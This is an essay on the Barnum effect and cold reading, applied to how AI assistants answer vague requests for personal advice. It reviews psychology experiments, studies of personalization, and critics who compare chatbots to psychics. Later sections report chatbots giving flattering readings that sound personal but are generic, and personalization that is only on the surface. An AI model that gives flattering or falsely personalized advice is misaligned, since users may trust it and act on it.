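# Vague Prompts, Generic Answers and the Barnum Effect in AI Advice

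## The Barnum effect and cold reading

The Barnum effect is people's tendency to rate statements that are true of nearly everyone as accurate descriptions of themselves. Psychologists also call it the Forer effect, after Bertram Forer, who tested it on a class of students and published the result in 1949. It helps explain why horoscopes, palm readings and some personality tests satisfy their customers, and performers who pose as psychics rely on it.

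The Barnum effect is now also relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People often ask them for personal advice while saying little about themselves, and a reply that would suit almost anyone can still feel personal to the person who asked. Some critics say that chatbots work the way psychics do. Judging that claim requires knowing what psychologists found, which is more complicated than the usual account.

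### Forer's classroom experiment

Forer worked at a Veterans Administration mental hygiene clinic in Los Angeles and also taught introductory psychology. He objected to how clinicians checked their own work. A psychologist would infer something about a client from a test, ask the client whether it was right, and count a yes as evidence for the test. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer called this check "personal validation" and argued that it proves nothing when the inference would hold for anyone. A night-club graphologist (a reader of character from handwriting) had recently defended his readings to Forer on the same grounds, that his customers agreed with them. Forer replied that a psychologist could give readings blindfolded and get the same agreement.

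Forer told his class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, a questionnaire about hobbies, reading, job duties and secret ambitions. The students asked to take it, and 39 of them filled it in. A week later each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. All the sketches were the same, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. Because there was a quiz that day, Forer could seat the students two seats apart without arousing suspicion, so nobody saw a neighbour's sheet.

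The statements included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", "Security is one of your major goals in life" and "You have a great need for other people to like and admire you". Another covered both possibilities by describing students as sociable at some times and reserved at others. Sentences like these are now known as Barnum statements. They are true of nearly everyone, but readers take them to describe themselves in particular.

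The students rated how well the test revealed personality, and then how well the sketch captured their own, on a scale from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect). Sixteen gave the sketch a 5, eighteen a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They also marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 of them on average. All but one agreed that they were self-critical, but only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

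Forer then asked who thought the test had done a good job, and nearly every hand went up. He read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar on their sheet. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing. At least a third of the students wanted copies to try on their friends.

The students' ratings of the test itself are more troubling. Thirty-eight of the 39 students gave it a 4 or a 5, and these ratings had no significant relation to how many statements a student had accepted. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that a modest amount of agreement makes people generally accepting, including of the test and whoever is using it. He thought overall judgments were more misleading than judgments of individual statements, and he told clinicians to test their own methods experimentally.

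Forer had no comparison group. No student received a real individual sketch or the astrology text with an honest label. So we cannot tell from his figures how much of the 4.26 came from the truth of the statements and how much from the belief that the sketch was personal.

The name came a few years later from Paul Meehl, a psychologist at Minnesota. His colleague Donald Paterson used to mock empty clinical reports as personality description "after the manner of P. T. Barnum", the showman. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) proposed the label "Barnum effect" to stigmatize such reports. According to the philosopher Denis Dutton (1988), in *The Cold Reading Technique*, there is no record of Barnum saying that a sucker is born every minute, but he did claim that his shows offered "a little something for everybody".

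Meehl's point was about base rates, meaning how common a trait is in a population. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients at a clinic have trouble relating to other people. A clinician who says this of every patient, without looking at any tests, will be right 95 times in 100 but will have learned nothing about the individual patients. The second half of Meehl's definition, which most later accounts omit, is that safe statements can hide a specific guess that is wrong. A patient who has agreed with nine statements may not notice that the tenth is false.

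### What strengthens the effect

After Forer, researchers mostly kept his procedure and changed one thing at a time. The best-supported influence on people's accuracy ratings is the belief that the text is about them. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, trace this line of work to a 1972 experiment in which C. R. Snyder and a colleague gave people a general sketch, telling some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. This manipulation is sham personalisation, which means telling people that a text is theirs alone when everyone receives the same one. Several later studies found the same effect. Two found no significant difference, though their results were mostly in the same direction.

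Snyder's 1974 horoscope experiment varied how much personal information the text was supposedly based on. Everyone received the same Barnum text, presented as a horoscope, and rated it from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). One group had given the "astrologer" no birth information, a second had given the month of birth, and a third had given the year, month and day. According to Dutton, the average ratings were 3.24, 3.76 and 4.38, respectively.

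Those numbers supply the comparison that Forer's class lacked. Presented with no personal basis, the text still scored a little above "average", presumably because much of it was true. Saying that it was based on a full birth date raised the score of the same text by more than a point. It is harder to say why, because an astrologer who asks for the exact day seems both to know more about you and to work more carefully. In *Cold Reading*, Hyman (1977) lists these as separate aids to belief: the client's conviction that the sketch is tailored, and the "mumbo jumbo" of elaborate procedure.

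People also accept a description more readily when it flatters them. In the 1950s the psychologist Norman Sundberg compared the sketches that students accepted most and least readily. Dickson and Kelly report that favourable statements outnumbered unfavourable ones by five to one in the most accepted sketches and by two to one in the least accepted. Later researchers wrote favourable and unfavourable versions and found the same preference. One team did not, but it had judges score the students' comments instead of asking the students for a rating, and two repeats that asked the students directly found the usual result. Making a statement more favourable can also make it true of more people, so some of the preference may be due to accuracy rather than vanity.

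However, personality sketches seem to be more convincing when they mix praise with a few faults than when they contain only praise. Hyman and his students collected statements that at least 80 percent of Harvard students endorsed, and mixed them in different proportions. The most convincing sketches had about 75 percent desirable statements that sounded specific and about 25 percent undesirable ones that sounded common to everybody, because the small faults made the rest believable.

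People believe a statement somewhat more simply because it is presented as a finding. Davies (1997), in *Evaluation of Self-Relevant Information*, had 71 college students judge personality statements either as feedback about themselves or as items on a test. The students rated the statements as more accurate when they were presented as feedback.

The evidence that people accept a reading more readily from a trusted source is weaker than popular accounts suggest. Hyman holds that an air of authority can make even a bad reading convincing. But when inexperienced students gave a Barnum sketch to their friends, the average rating was 4.05, compared with 4.38 when a psychologist gave the sketch in an earlier experiment. The researchers judged the two about equally well accepted. Dickson and Kelly conclude from the whole literature that the status of the source matters mainly when the feedback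 is unfavourable, since people accept bad news more readily from someone important. Presenting a sketch as a computer printout rather than in handwriting made no significant difference.

The last ingredient is that the statements hold for most people. Sundberg had two experienced psychologists write a real sketch for each of 44 students from the results of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long, carefully standardised questionnaire. Each student then chose between the real sketch and a fake one meant to fit anyone, and 26 of the 44 chose the fake. Hyman takes this to mean that general statements can persuade better than expert ones. I think the split is close enough to chance that it shows only that the students failed to tell the two apart, rather than that they preferred the fake. That is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to validate a test by asking the client.

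### Where the mistake lies

Forer subtitled his paper "a classroom demonstration of gullibility", and the word remained in use. In 1979 the psychologist C. Layne replied that the students were being rational. If you are sometimes critical of yourself and someone tells you so, you are right to agree. Dickson and Kelly side with Layne. They write that people accept many Barnum statements because the statements fit and because there is nothing else to compare them with. They doubt that many people would accept a specific false statement, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey.

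This seems to me a correct defence of the true/false ratings, but it does not cover everything the subjects did. Dutton points out that people who merely recognised a common truth would hardly call the text "Surprisingly accurate and specific in description", as one subject did. Nor would they credit the test that supposedly produced it.

In Forer's class, 38 of 39 students agreed that they were self-critical. Knowing only that a student had agreed would narrow a search for that student from 39 people to 38. The statement is true but barely distinguishes the student from the others, so it is a mistake for the student to treat it as self-knowledge. A "yes" is evidence that a test works only if it is more likely when the test works than when it does not. Nearly everyone accepts a statement like this in either case, so a "yes" should hardly change one's opinion of the test.

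Researchers disagree about how deep this mistake goes. In two studies that Dickson and Kelly review, people rated "their" sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. But when R. L. Greene asked students in 1977 whether the sketch described them as unique persons, they said that it did not, and that it would fit their classmates just as well. Greene and a colleague later compared Barnum sketches with real test feedback, and students found the Barnum version more accurate but less individual. So people can distinguish an accurate description from one that is unique to them when a question prompts them to, but it is unclear whether they do so unprompted.

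An experiment Hyman ran in the 1950s supports the same conclusion. He gave one personality sketch to all the students, telling half that it came from an astrologer and half that it came from a new "Harvard" personality test. The two groups rated the individual statements similarly, but the test group rated the sketch as a whole higher and thought it described them in particular very accurately. The astrology group, who had a low opinion of astrology, said such general statements would fit anyone; a little suspicion of the source was apparently enough to make them notice this.

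### Cold reading

Cold reading is the art of seeming to know a stranger by making likely guesses and building on the stranger's reactions. Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, had practised it himself as a teenager, when he read palms for money and came to believe in palmistry. Then a fellow performer suggested that he tell a few clients the opposite of what their lines indicated, and clients received those readings just as well.

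He says the cold reader starts by assuming that people are more alike than different, that their troubles come from the same transitions (work, marriage, children, old age), and that they visit a reader because of love, money or health. The reading then goes roughly as follows.

1. The reader sets the stage. He is modest about his gift and tells the client that success depends on her cooperation, since she may have to translate his words into the terms of her own life. Hyman thinks this the most important step of all. It makes her search her memory for a match, and it makes any miss her fault.
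2. He looks her over. Clothes, jewellery, hands, posture and speech suggest her age, income and habits, and he knows what people of that sort usually worry about.
3. He opens with broad remarks on one kind of problem after another and watches her face and eyes. Her reactions steer him toward the right one.
4. He "fishes", which means phrasing a guess as a question. If she reacts well he turns it into an assertion. Often she answers the question and adds more besides.
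5. He lets her talk, waits a while, and returns what she said in other words.

The client tends to forget the fourth and fifth steps. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client did about 75 percent of the talking and afterwards insisted that she had not said a word.

He also retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a young woman who visited a reader in the 1930s. She wore expensive jewellery, a wedding band, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader guessed that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now worked on her feet. He worked out, correctly, that another man had proposed and that she felt guilty about marrying again so soon. He advised her to go ahead because that was what she had come to hear. The story is an anecdote, and magicians tend not to pass on their failures.

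A fixed Barnum text doesn't adapt in this way. Forer's sketch would have read the same however the students reacted. Psi Encyclopedia's *Cold Reading*, an article from the Society for Psychical Research, separates "static" readings, which rely on what clients have in common, from "dynamic" ones, which depend on interaction. In practice, performers mix the two. Dutton describes a night-club act in which a blindfolded magician recited memorised speeches to members of the audience while his assistant signalled each person's sex and rough age through choice of words. The six categories this gave him were enough for the act.

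Barnum statements and cold readings also mislead clients in different ways. A client impressed by a Barnum statement overestimates how distinctive it is. A client impressed by a good cold reading may have heard facts that really are distinctive, but doesn't realize that she supplied them herself. Psi Encyclopedia notes that there is little experimental support for the common claim that clients remember the hits and forget the misses, though it sounds plausible.

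Hot reading means seeming to know a stranger by using facts gathered beforehand. The performer's assistant may search a coat the client left outside, or the performer may look the client up on social media. Hyman counts such research as an optional part of cold reading, while Psi Encyclopedia objects that a reader who has done it does not come to the client cold. I follow the stricter usage because the two methods draw on different information, so a hot reader can say something specific before the client speaks.

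Most of this research concerns descriptions of people, but Hyman also describes an experiment on advice by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Subjects believed they were trying out a new form of counselling. Each described the background of a serious personal problem and then put yes-or-no questions to a counsellor in the next room, whose answers came from a table of random numbers. The typical subject nevertheless felt sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound and helpful advice. Hyman gives no counts, so the experiment doesn't measure how common this reaction was, but it illustrates how much listeners can do on their own to fit answers to their problems. In the same article, Hyman called Joseph Weizenbaum's early computer program Doctor, which imitated a therapist by turning typed remarks into questions, "a primitive cold reader".

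### Vague prompts

A person who types a question to an AI assistant may reveal even less than a client who visits a cold reader, because the reader can at least see the client. A vague prompt, which researchers call "underspecified", omits facts on which the right answer depends. An example is "I feel stuck at work. What should I do?"

The person who sends it might be bored after eight years in the same post, with a year's salary in the bank. Or she might have a manager who blocks every promotion and a visa that lapses soon after she resigns. Quitting to look around could be sensible for the first person but disastrous for the second. The visa is a decision-changing fact, one that would change the right advice, and the assistant can't infer it from the nine words. An assistant that answers at once can suggest working out what feels wrong, talking to the manager and quietly looking at other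 openings. Both people could feel that this advice fit their situation.

A prompt is vague when it leaves out information the answer depends on, however long it is. "How many kilometres is five miles?" is short but includes everything needed to answer it. Someone could write three pages about a miserable job, recounting every quarrel, and not mention that their visa depends on staying in it.

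## How true, specific, applicable and well-fitting advice differ

A reply to a vague prompt can be true, specific, applicable or well-fitting. These four qualities are easy to confuse, but a reply can have one and lack another.

Advice is true if its factual claims are correct. It is specific to the extent that it suits this person and not others who might have asked. It is applicable if acting on it would help this person, given their real circumstances. Perceived fit is how well the person feels the advice suits them. Asking users whether an answer suited them measures perceived fit, which is a poor guide to the other three.

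Product advice can be true without being applicable. For example, a recommendation could accurately describe a five-seat car to a family that needs six seats. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) counts a recommendation as good only if it meets the buyer's fixed requirements, gets the facts about the product right and reasonably balances the buyer's other wishes.

An answer to the "stuck at work" prompt can have some of the four properties without the others. Suppose the prompt comes from the woman whose manager blocks every promotion and whose visa would lapse soon after she resigned. The table below gives five made-up answers, with a guess at her reaction in the last column.

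| Answer | True? | Specific to her? | Would it serve her? | Would it feel right to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Many people change employers several times in a career." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Resign now and find a new visa sponsor. You can stay for a year after your last day." | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Don't resign this month, because nobody hires in December." | No | No | Yes | No |
| "You have outgrown everyone there. Resign tomorrow and better offers will find you." | No | No | No | Probably |
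| "Your manager won't promote you, so look for an employer who will sponsor your visa, and stay until you have one." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The answer about sponsors addresses her situation and hardly anyone else's, but it gets the deadline wrong, and she knows enough to distrust it. The December answer is right to advise waiting, because that keeps her visa alive, but the reason it gives is wrong, since some employers do hire in December. The flattering answer's only merit is that she might like it. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports that people found even fictitious predictions more valid and more personal when they were favourable.

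The last answer has all four properties, but an assistant could write it from her nine words only by luck, because they don't mention the visa or the manager.

### Specificity in bits

A statement is specific relative to a comparison group, and the natural group is everyone who might have sent the same prompt. If 1,000 people type that they feel stuck at work, "You sometimes wonder whether you chose the right career" might be true of 900 of them, so learning that it is true of the sender rules out only 100. "You would lose the right to live here if you resigned" might be true of 50, so learning that it is true of the sender rules out 950.

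Information theory, the mathematics of communication, measures this in bits. One bit is enough information to halve the group. If a statement is true of a share *p* of the group, learning that it is true of the sender provides log₂(1/*p*) bits. A statement true of 90 percent of the group provides about 0.15 bits, and one true of 5 percent provides about 4.3 bits. Singling out one person among 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

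Even many Barnum statements together convey little information. Suppose a sketch has 13 statements, as Forer's did, and each is true of 90 percent of people, independently of the others. All 13 would be true of about a quarter of people, so the whole sketch would convey about 2 bits, less than half as much as the single statement about the visa.

If we assume that each statement was true of the students who accepted it, Forer's statement about being self-critical, which all but one accepted, conveyed about 0.04 bits of information. The one about unrealistic aspirations, which fewer than a third accepted, conveyed 1.7. Forer made the same point by noting that having two eyes doesn't help to tell one vertebrate from another. He thought that nearly everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and that people differ in how strong each trait is. A statement about degree, such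 as "You are more self-critical than 95 in 100 of your classmates", would convey 4.3 bits if it were true.

A reader cannot easily estimate *p* because she sees only her own case out of 1,000. Training seems to help. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1976 study in which first-year psychology students could not tell genuine personality sketches from Barnum ones by how informative or useful they were, while clinical psychology students rated the genuine statements significantly higher on both.

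In this comparison group, "It sounds as if you're feeling stuck" is true of all 1,000 senders, so it conveys zero bits. Repeating a prompt back to its sender may be kind or help check that the assistant has understood, but it adds no specificity. When a prompt is so detailed that nobody else would have sent it, the useful comparison group is people who asked the same question about different circumstances.

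For a recommendation, *p* is the share of the group it would suit. Nobody knows these shares for career advice, and estimating them is a separate problem.

Specificity in this sense also differs from detail. Language researchers often use the word to mean the level of detail in a sentence. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (Ko, Durrett and Li, 2019) uses it this way. One of its examples of a specific sentence gives the average amount that women spend on mascara, but a woman who reads this detailed figure learns nothing about herself. When Ko and colleagues tested a chatbot, they had people judge the usefulness of its replies separately from their level of detail.

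### When generic advice is a fault

Most people who ask what to do about sudden chest pain should get it checked. That advice could save the life of the person asking, even though it contains almost no information about them.

A personality description is supposed to tell you something specific to you. If it fits everybody, it has failed, even if it is true, as Layne said Barnum statements often are. Advice is supposed to lead to a good result, so it needs to be specific to you only if others who might have asked need different advice.

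Two people need different advice when a fact about them changes which option is best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resigning to look around is worth +3 to the bored worker with savings and −8 to the woman with the visa, while looking for a job before resigning is worth +2 to each. The best choice differs between them, so the visa is a decision-changing fact. The length of their commutes might make both options better or worse by the same amount, which would not change the best choice. Generic advice can also be a sensible compromise. If everyone is told to look before resigning, the bored worker ends up one point below the best option and the visa holder gets her best option.

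Medicine has a well-developed version of this idea. A "prognostic" marker indicates how a patient is likely to fare regardless of treatment, while a "predictive" marker indicates how much the patient would gain from a particular treatment. *Distinguishing prognostic and predictive biomarkers* gives the example of a common type of lung cancer, for which doctors routinely used a patient's sex and the tumour's tissue type to choose treatments. Both turned out to be prognostic, indicating how patients would fare but not which treatment would help them more.

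Even a predictive marker may leave the decision unchanged. If a drug adds six months of life for patients with a marker and two months for those without it, both groups should probably take it. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* explains that a marker can guide the choice of treatment only if there is a "qualitative" interaction, meaning that the better treatment for one group is the worse one for the other. (Side effects and costs can tip a decision too, so for advice the test is which option is best overall.)

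A fact that predicts how well someone will do is easy to mistake for one that should change the advice they get. *Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma* warns that if everyone in a trial takes the drug, a high response rate among patients with a marker doesn't show whether the marker should guide treatment, since those patients might have done well on chemotherapy too. Similarly, if people with savings are happier after resigning, that doesn't show that savings should change the advice, because people with savings may be happier whatever they do.

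One way to look for decision-changing facts is to add a fact to the prompt and see whether the recommendation changes. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) tested eight narrower versions of each question to see whether the model still recommended the same option. A switch shows that the model treats the added fact as decision-changing, but not that it is right to do so.

Whether advice fits can depend on what the user wants from the exchange. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) includes a test prompt from a teacher who is retiring after 34 years because of failing health and no longer knows who they are without a classroom. The decision is made and the teacher is grieving, so the benchmark counts suggestions of tutoring or volunteering as mistakes. Another retiring teacher might welcome them. Likewise, some people who say they feel stuck at work want a plan, and others want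 to complain.

For other questions, no fact about the user would change the answer. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) lists several kinds that don't need a personalized answer, including translations, reformatting and questions with a single correct answer.

Medical guideline panels have to decide openly how generic their advice can be, and many use a grading system called GRADE. *Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy (DRACMA) Guideline update* explains that a recommendation is "strong" if most fully informed patients would want to follow it and only a small proportion would not. It is "conditional" if a majority would but many would not, so the clinician has to help each patient choose. A strong recommendation is therefore generic advice with a reason to expect few exceptions. According to *UK clinical guideline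 for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, good evidence and a large gap between benefits and harms favour a strong recommendation, while variation in what people value favours a conditional one.

Experiments on health messages also suggest that generic advice is hard to improve on when the right action is the same for nearly everyone. They test "tailored" messages, which *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* defines as messages fitted to an individual rather than to a subgroup. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* covers 12 studies of tailored messages about exercise. Tailored messages significantly increased exercise in all six studies that compared them with no message or an unrelated one, but in only one of the six that compared them with a generic message about exercise. Three more of those six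 favored the tailored messages, but not significantly.

Small studies can miss real differences, so this doesn't prove that tailoring is useless. All 12 studies tailored the message to how ready the reader was to change. Readiness may affect how best to persuade someone, but exercising more is good advice for most readers at any stage, so we should expect only a small gain from tailoring to readiness. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* likewise reports that tailoring printed health messages has a small effect on behaviour, and that the size of the effect depends on which fact about the reader the writers use.

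The defence of generic advice fails when some fact would change the decision, most plainly when the user has already supplied that fact. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared advice from four models, most of them small, on 11,565 forum posts with the highest-scoring reply to each post from the forum's members. In one case the members' reply was to leave, while the model suggested an open conversation about how the partner's behaviour made the poster feel. The forum used words such as "boundaries" and "healing" much more for some topics than for others, and the models' use of them varied less than half as much. A popular reply may be wrong, especially when readers have heard only one side of a quarrel. Still, advice to have an open conversation, which is good for many couples, may be dangerous for someone whose partner is abusive.

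### Advice that only looks personal

The advice "After eight years in the same post, and with a year's salary in the bank, you can afford to resign and look around" would be excellent for the bored worker. For the woman with the visa, it would be precise but harmful, and it wouldn't be specific to her because its details describe someone else. She could at least notice that those details were wrong. If the assistant wrote only "Resign and take some time to look around", there would be no false statement to alert her.

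Correct details about a user can still make advice worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they can lead models to leave out useful options. The study put 100 open-ended requests for advice to 13 models on behalf of 50 personas. Without a user profile, the models' answers included between 71 and 87 percent of the options useful to the persona. With a profile, they included between 34 and 53 percent, and the omissions varied with facts such as age and gender. Omissions aren't always a fault, since a short list of the best options can be better than a long one. A model also drew up the lists of useful options, and human checkers agreed with it about 84 percent of the time.

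An answer can also repeat the user's details and then give the same advice anyone would get. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, found that 97 to 100 percent of three models' replies to people seeking emotional support restated something the person had said. Across six models, most replies followed the same basic sequence of moves, starting with paraphrase and reassurance.

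Developers sometimes ask for personal touches explicitly. One test prompt in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) allows the model to personalise the framing or examples "even if the core answer is the same for everyone". This can be helpful, since a nurse may understand a budgeting rule better from an example about night shifts, although the example doesn't make the rule any more specific to her.

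Scoring schemes can reward advice that uses a person's details but would recommend the same thing to anyone. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) gives its top personalisation score to responses that integrate key details from the user's profile, give highly relevant guidance and match the user's personality in tone. The scale penalises superficial mentions of a detail, but it doesn't measure whether a user with a different profile would have received a different recommendation.

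Much of this decoration seems easy to remove. Wang and colleagues also asked questions whose answers don't depend on who is asking, and scored each model from 0 to 100, where 100 means no needless personal references. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0. When the models also had memories of earlier conversations, Haiku scored 15.6, which rose to 91.0 when it had to first consider whether it needed the personal information.

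A subtler problem is advice that depends on the user, but mainly on one fact. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for an investment portfolio for each. The profiles varied age, income, savings and other facts almost independently, so Ross and Lo could fit a statistical model to see which facts predicted the recommendations. In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk carried 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income carried very little. Only the largest model, GPT-5.4, spread the weight more widely.

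Cautious and bold clients got different portfolios, so the advice was somewhat specific. But two equally bold clients could get much the same portfolio even if one would need the money in three years and the other in thirty. Ross and Lo call this merely "the appearance" of personalised advice. They base their argument on legal standards for investment advice, which require an adviser to consider income and time horizon as well as attitude to risk, and they don't claim to know the right portfolio for any client. Someone could reject their conclusion on the grounds that income and time horizon rarely change the right portfolio, but that is hard to believe about time horizon.

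Users seem to distinguish personal advice from useful advice. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots drew on a survey the participant had filled in, some on earlier conversations and some on neither. Participants rated both personalised versions as much more personal than the plain one, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations, but no more useful, competent or appropriate.

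### When the user does the fitting

Some generic answers help because the user fits them to her own case. Suppose the assistant had asked the woman with the visa, "What would have to change for you to want to stay, and what would you lose by leaving?" Both questions would suit any of the 1,000 senders. But the second might remind her of the visa, and she might decide to find a sponsor before resigning. Her plan would be specific and applicable even though the reply was generic.

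*Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) describes one such style, "reflective inquiry", in which the assistant gives no direct advice, paraphrases what the user has said and asks open-ended questions. The paper also includes a sample reply that lists what people in this position often do, such as improving their current job, searching for a new one or changing career. The argument for such replies is that the user knows far more about her life than the assistant does, and that the decision should be hers. If the question helps her think, it would have helped just as much had the assistant known nothing about her.

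The objection is that she will credit the assistant rather than the poster or herself. Forer told his class that people tend to credit the person behind a vague statement with far more insight than he has. Dickson and Kelly cite several studies in which people trusted both the test and its interpreter more after receiving feedback on their personality. Garfinkel's subjects felt that a counsellor understood them even though his answers were random. If the woman believes that the assistant understood her situation, she may trust it next time about how long the visa rules let her stay, which she can't work out by reflection.

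Fitting a general statement to oneself can also distort one's view of oneself or one's situation. In a 1974 experiment that Dickson and Kelly describe, people who had read an astrological profile calling them dominant and fond of change later rated themselves higher on those traits than people whose profile said the reverse. Someone who reads that feeling stuck means she has outgrown her job may start noticing evidence that she has. Reflection is also limited to what the user already knows. If she doesn't realise that her visa depends on her job, she is unlikely to discover it by answering an open question.

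She is better off for having considered the question, so these objections don't make it bad advice. They are reasons not to let her think it was chosen for her, and an assistant could easily tell her that it would ask anyone who felt stuck the same question.

Saying so might have a downside, because people may be more willing to act on advice that feels personal. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media* describes a study of tailored diet newsletters in which readers who felt the information applied to them increased their fruit and vegetable consumption more than other readers did. But readers who already wanted to change their diet may have been more likely to feel the newsletters applied to them, so the feeling may not have caused the change.

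## The argument that chatbots work like psychics

In February 2023 the journalist Martin Bryant posted a description of himself by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The first paragraph was a fair summary of his public life and mentioned that he had tweeted about aliens invading Earth. The second said that he sometimes makes assumptions that may not be fair, and that he could be more open-minded. The blogger Terence Eden asked readers of *How much of AI's recent success is due to the Forer Effect?* (2023) to reread the second paragraph as if it were about them. He attributed its appeal to the Barnum effect, and wrote that using ChatGPT sometimes feels like a cold reading.

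Bjarnason (2023), a web developer in Iceland, turned the comparison into a theory in his essay *The LLMentalist Effect*. (LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of text-predicting program behind ChatGPT and Claude.) Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of these models, called the essay "damning and correct" in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?* Bjarnason's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

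1. A chatbot's replies are statistically generic. The model produces a likely continuation of the text it receives, without understanding it.
2. The keenest users are people who already wanted to believe in AI, and they supply the meaning by treating generic replies as responses to them in particular.
3. Companies train chatbots on human ratings, which reward answers that feel accurate.
4. So the impression of an intelligent partner with insight into the user is the user's own work.

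Bjarnason mainly wants to explain why people think chatbots are intelligent, and he says little about personal advice. But the same reasoning could explain why a woman who feels stuck at work thinks a chatbot has understood her problem.

### The parallel with a psychic's show

Bjarnason describes a psychic's show in six stages and finds a counterpart to each in the use of a chatbot.

| Stage | At the psychic's show | With the chatbot |
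|---|---|---|
| The audience | Believers buy most of the tickets | AI enthusiasts are the most active users |
| The setting | Staff dim the lights and research the audience, and everyone knows that "spirits" can be unclear | Publicity promises near-human machines, and talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses errors |
| First contact | The psychic makes a guess that suits part of the audience and watches who reacts | The user types a prompt; most take the answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
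| The test | A reaction brings a burst of questions that sound specific | Users who find the replies convincing stay |
| The loop | The psychic makes one likely guess after another, and the client finds a match for each | The user asks more questions and finds each plausible reply more convincing |
| The verdict | The client believes in the psychic's powers | The user believes that the chatbot reasons |

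Much of this would also be true of a service that works. People who expect a dentist to help them are more likely to book an appointment, forgive a sore jaw and recommend her afterwards. Enthusiasm is evidence of an illusion only if an illusion would produce more of it than a useful product would. So the parallel with psychics depends on the middle stages, where the chatbot's replies supposedly sound specific but are generic.

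The parallel is weakest at the start of a conversation. A psychic speaks first and has to find someone the guess suits, but a chatbot doesn't have to guess the subject because the user speaks first and chooses it. What a chatbot does is closer to a later step in Hyman's account of cold reading, in which the reader lets the client talk and then repeats her own words back to her.

Bjarnason also lists the verbal devices that psychics use. Besides Barnum statements, they include the "vanishing negative", a question such as "You don't play the piano?", which the psychic can claim as a hit whether the answer is yes or no. Another is "shotgunning", or making many guesses so that one is bound to be right. He believes that training has optimised chatbots to produce such statements, but he doesn't count how often they do. *A psychic's con*, a critical post on Freethought Blogs, replies that chatbots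 don't talk like this, but it doesn't give a count either.

### A personality reading from a few notes

The programmer Simon Willison gave a better example in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* (2024). In October 2024, people were asking ChatGPT to use all their past interactions to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves, and many found the answers insightful. ChatGPT had a memory feature that saved short notes about the user and added them to later conversations. Willison compared the answer he got with the notes ChatGPT had saved about him.

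He usually kept the feature off, so there were few notes. They recorded that he programmed in Python on a Mac, did some public speaking and consulting, had several open-source projects and was setting up a test version of a website. From these notes, ChatGPT wrote a paragraph praising his "consistent focus on blending efficiency with creativity" and his natural ability to make tools that were robust and "unexpectedly resourceful", citing two of his projects as evidence.

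This combines hot reading with Barnum statements. The projects were his, and ChatGPT took them from the stored notes. The character traits would suit almost any programmer who publishes tools, and few would object to them. The accurate details make the praise more believable, much as Meehl warned that readers can accept a doubtful statement when it comes with a run of safe ones.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern, "advice inflation", in which a model answers a neutral request for information with advice on what to do, tailored to the user's profile.

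Willison's example is a single case, and he chose it to make a point. He accepts that someone who had left the memory on longer and asked more revealing questions might get an answer based more on their personality. He also thinks such a prompt can start useful reflection, as long as users first read the notes the answer will draw on. When he read his own notes, the illusion "instantly fell apart".

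### Likely replies and generic replies

A "statistically plausible" reply need not be "statistically generic", although Bjarnason treats the two as nearly the same. A language model estimates which words are likely given the text so far, so if that text is specific, a likely continuation can be too. Suppose someone writes that her visa lapses sixty days after she resigns and that her manager has blocked two promotions. A likely reply will discuss finding another sponsor, which would be useless advice for most people who feel stuck at work.

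If she writes only that she feels stuck, the reply is likely to be one that suits most people who write that. Replies to vague prompts therefore tend to be generic, but the cause is the missing information, and a human adviser who saw only those nine words would have the same problem. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff object more generally to dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors (a token is a word or part of one). They argue that critics who do this don't establish which critical capacities the models lack.

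*A psychic's con* describes a counterexample. Its author was polishing a Japanese blade and kept getting horrible results. ChatGPT told him that the stones he had learned to use on another kind of steel were wrong for this blade, and suggested others. An expert he phoned the next day agreed about the stones. This is an anecdote from an enthusiast, but the advice was checkable and would be wrong for many other blades, which is hard to say of a Barnum statement.

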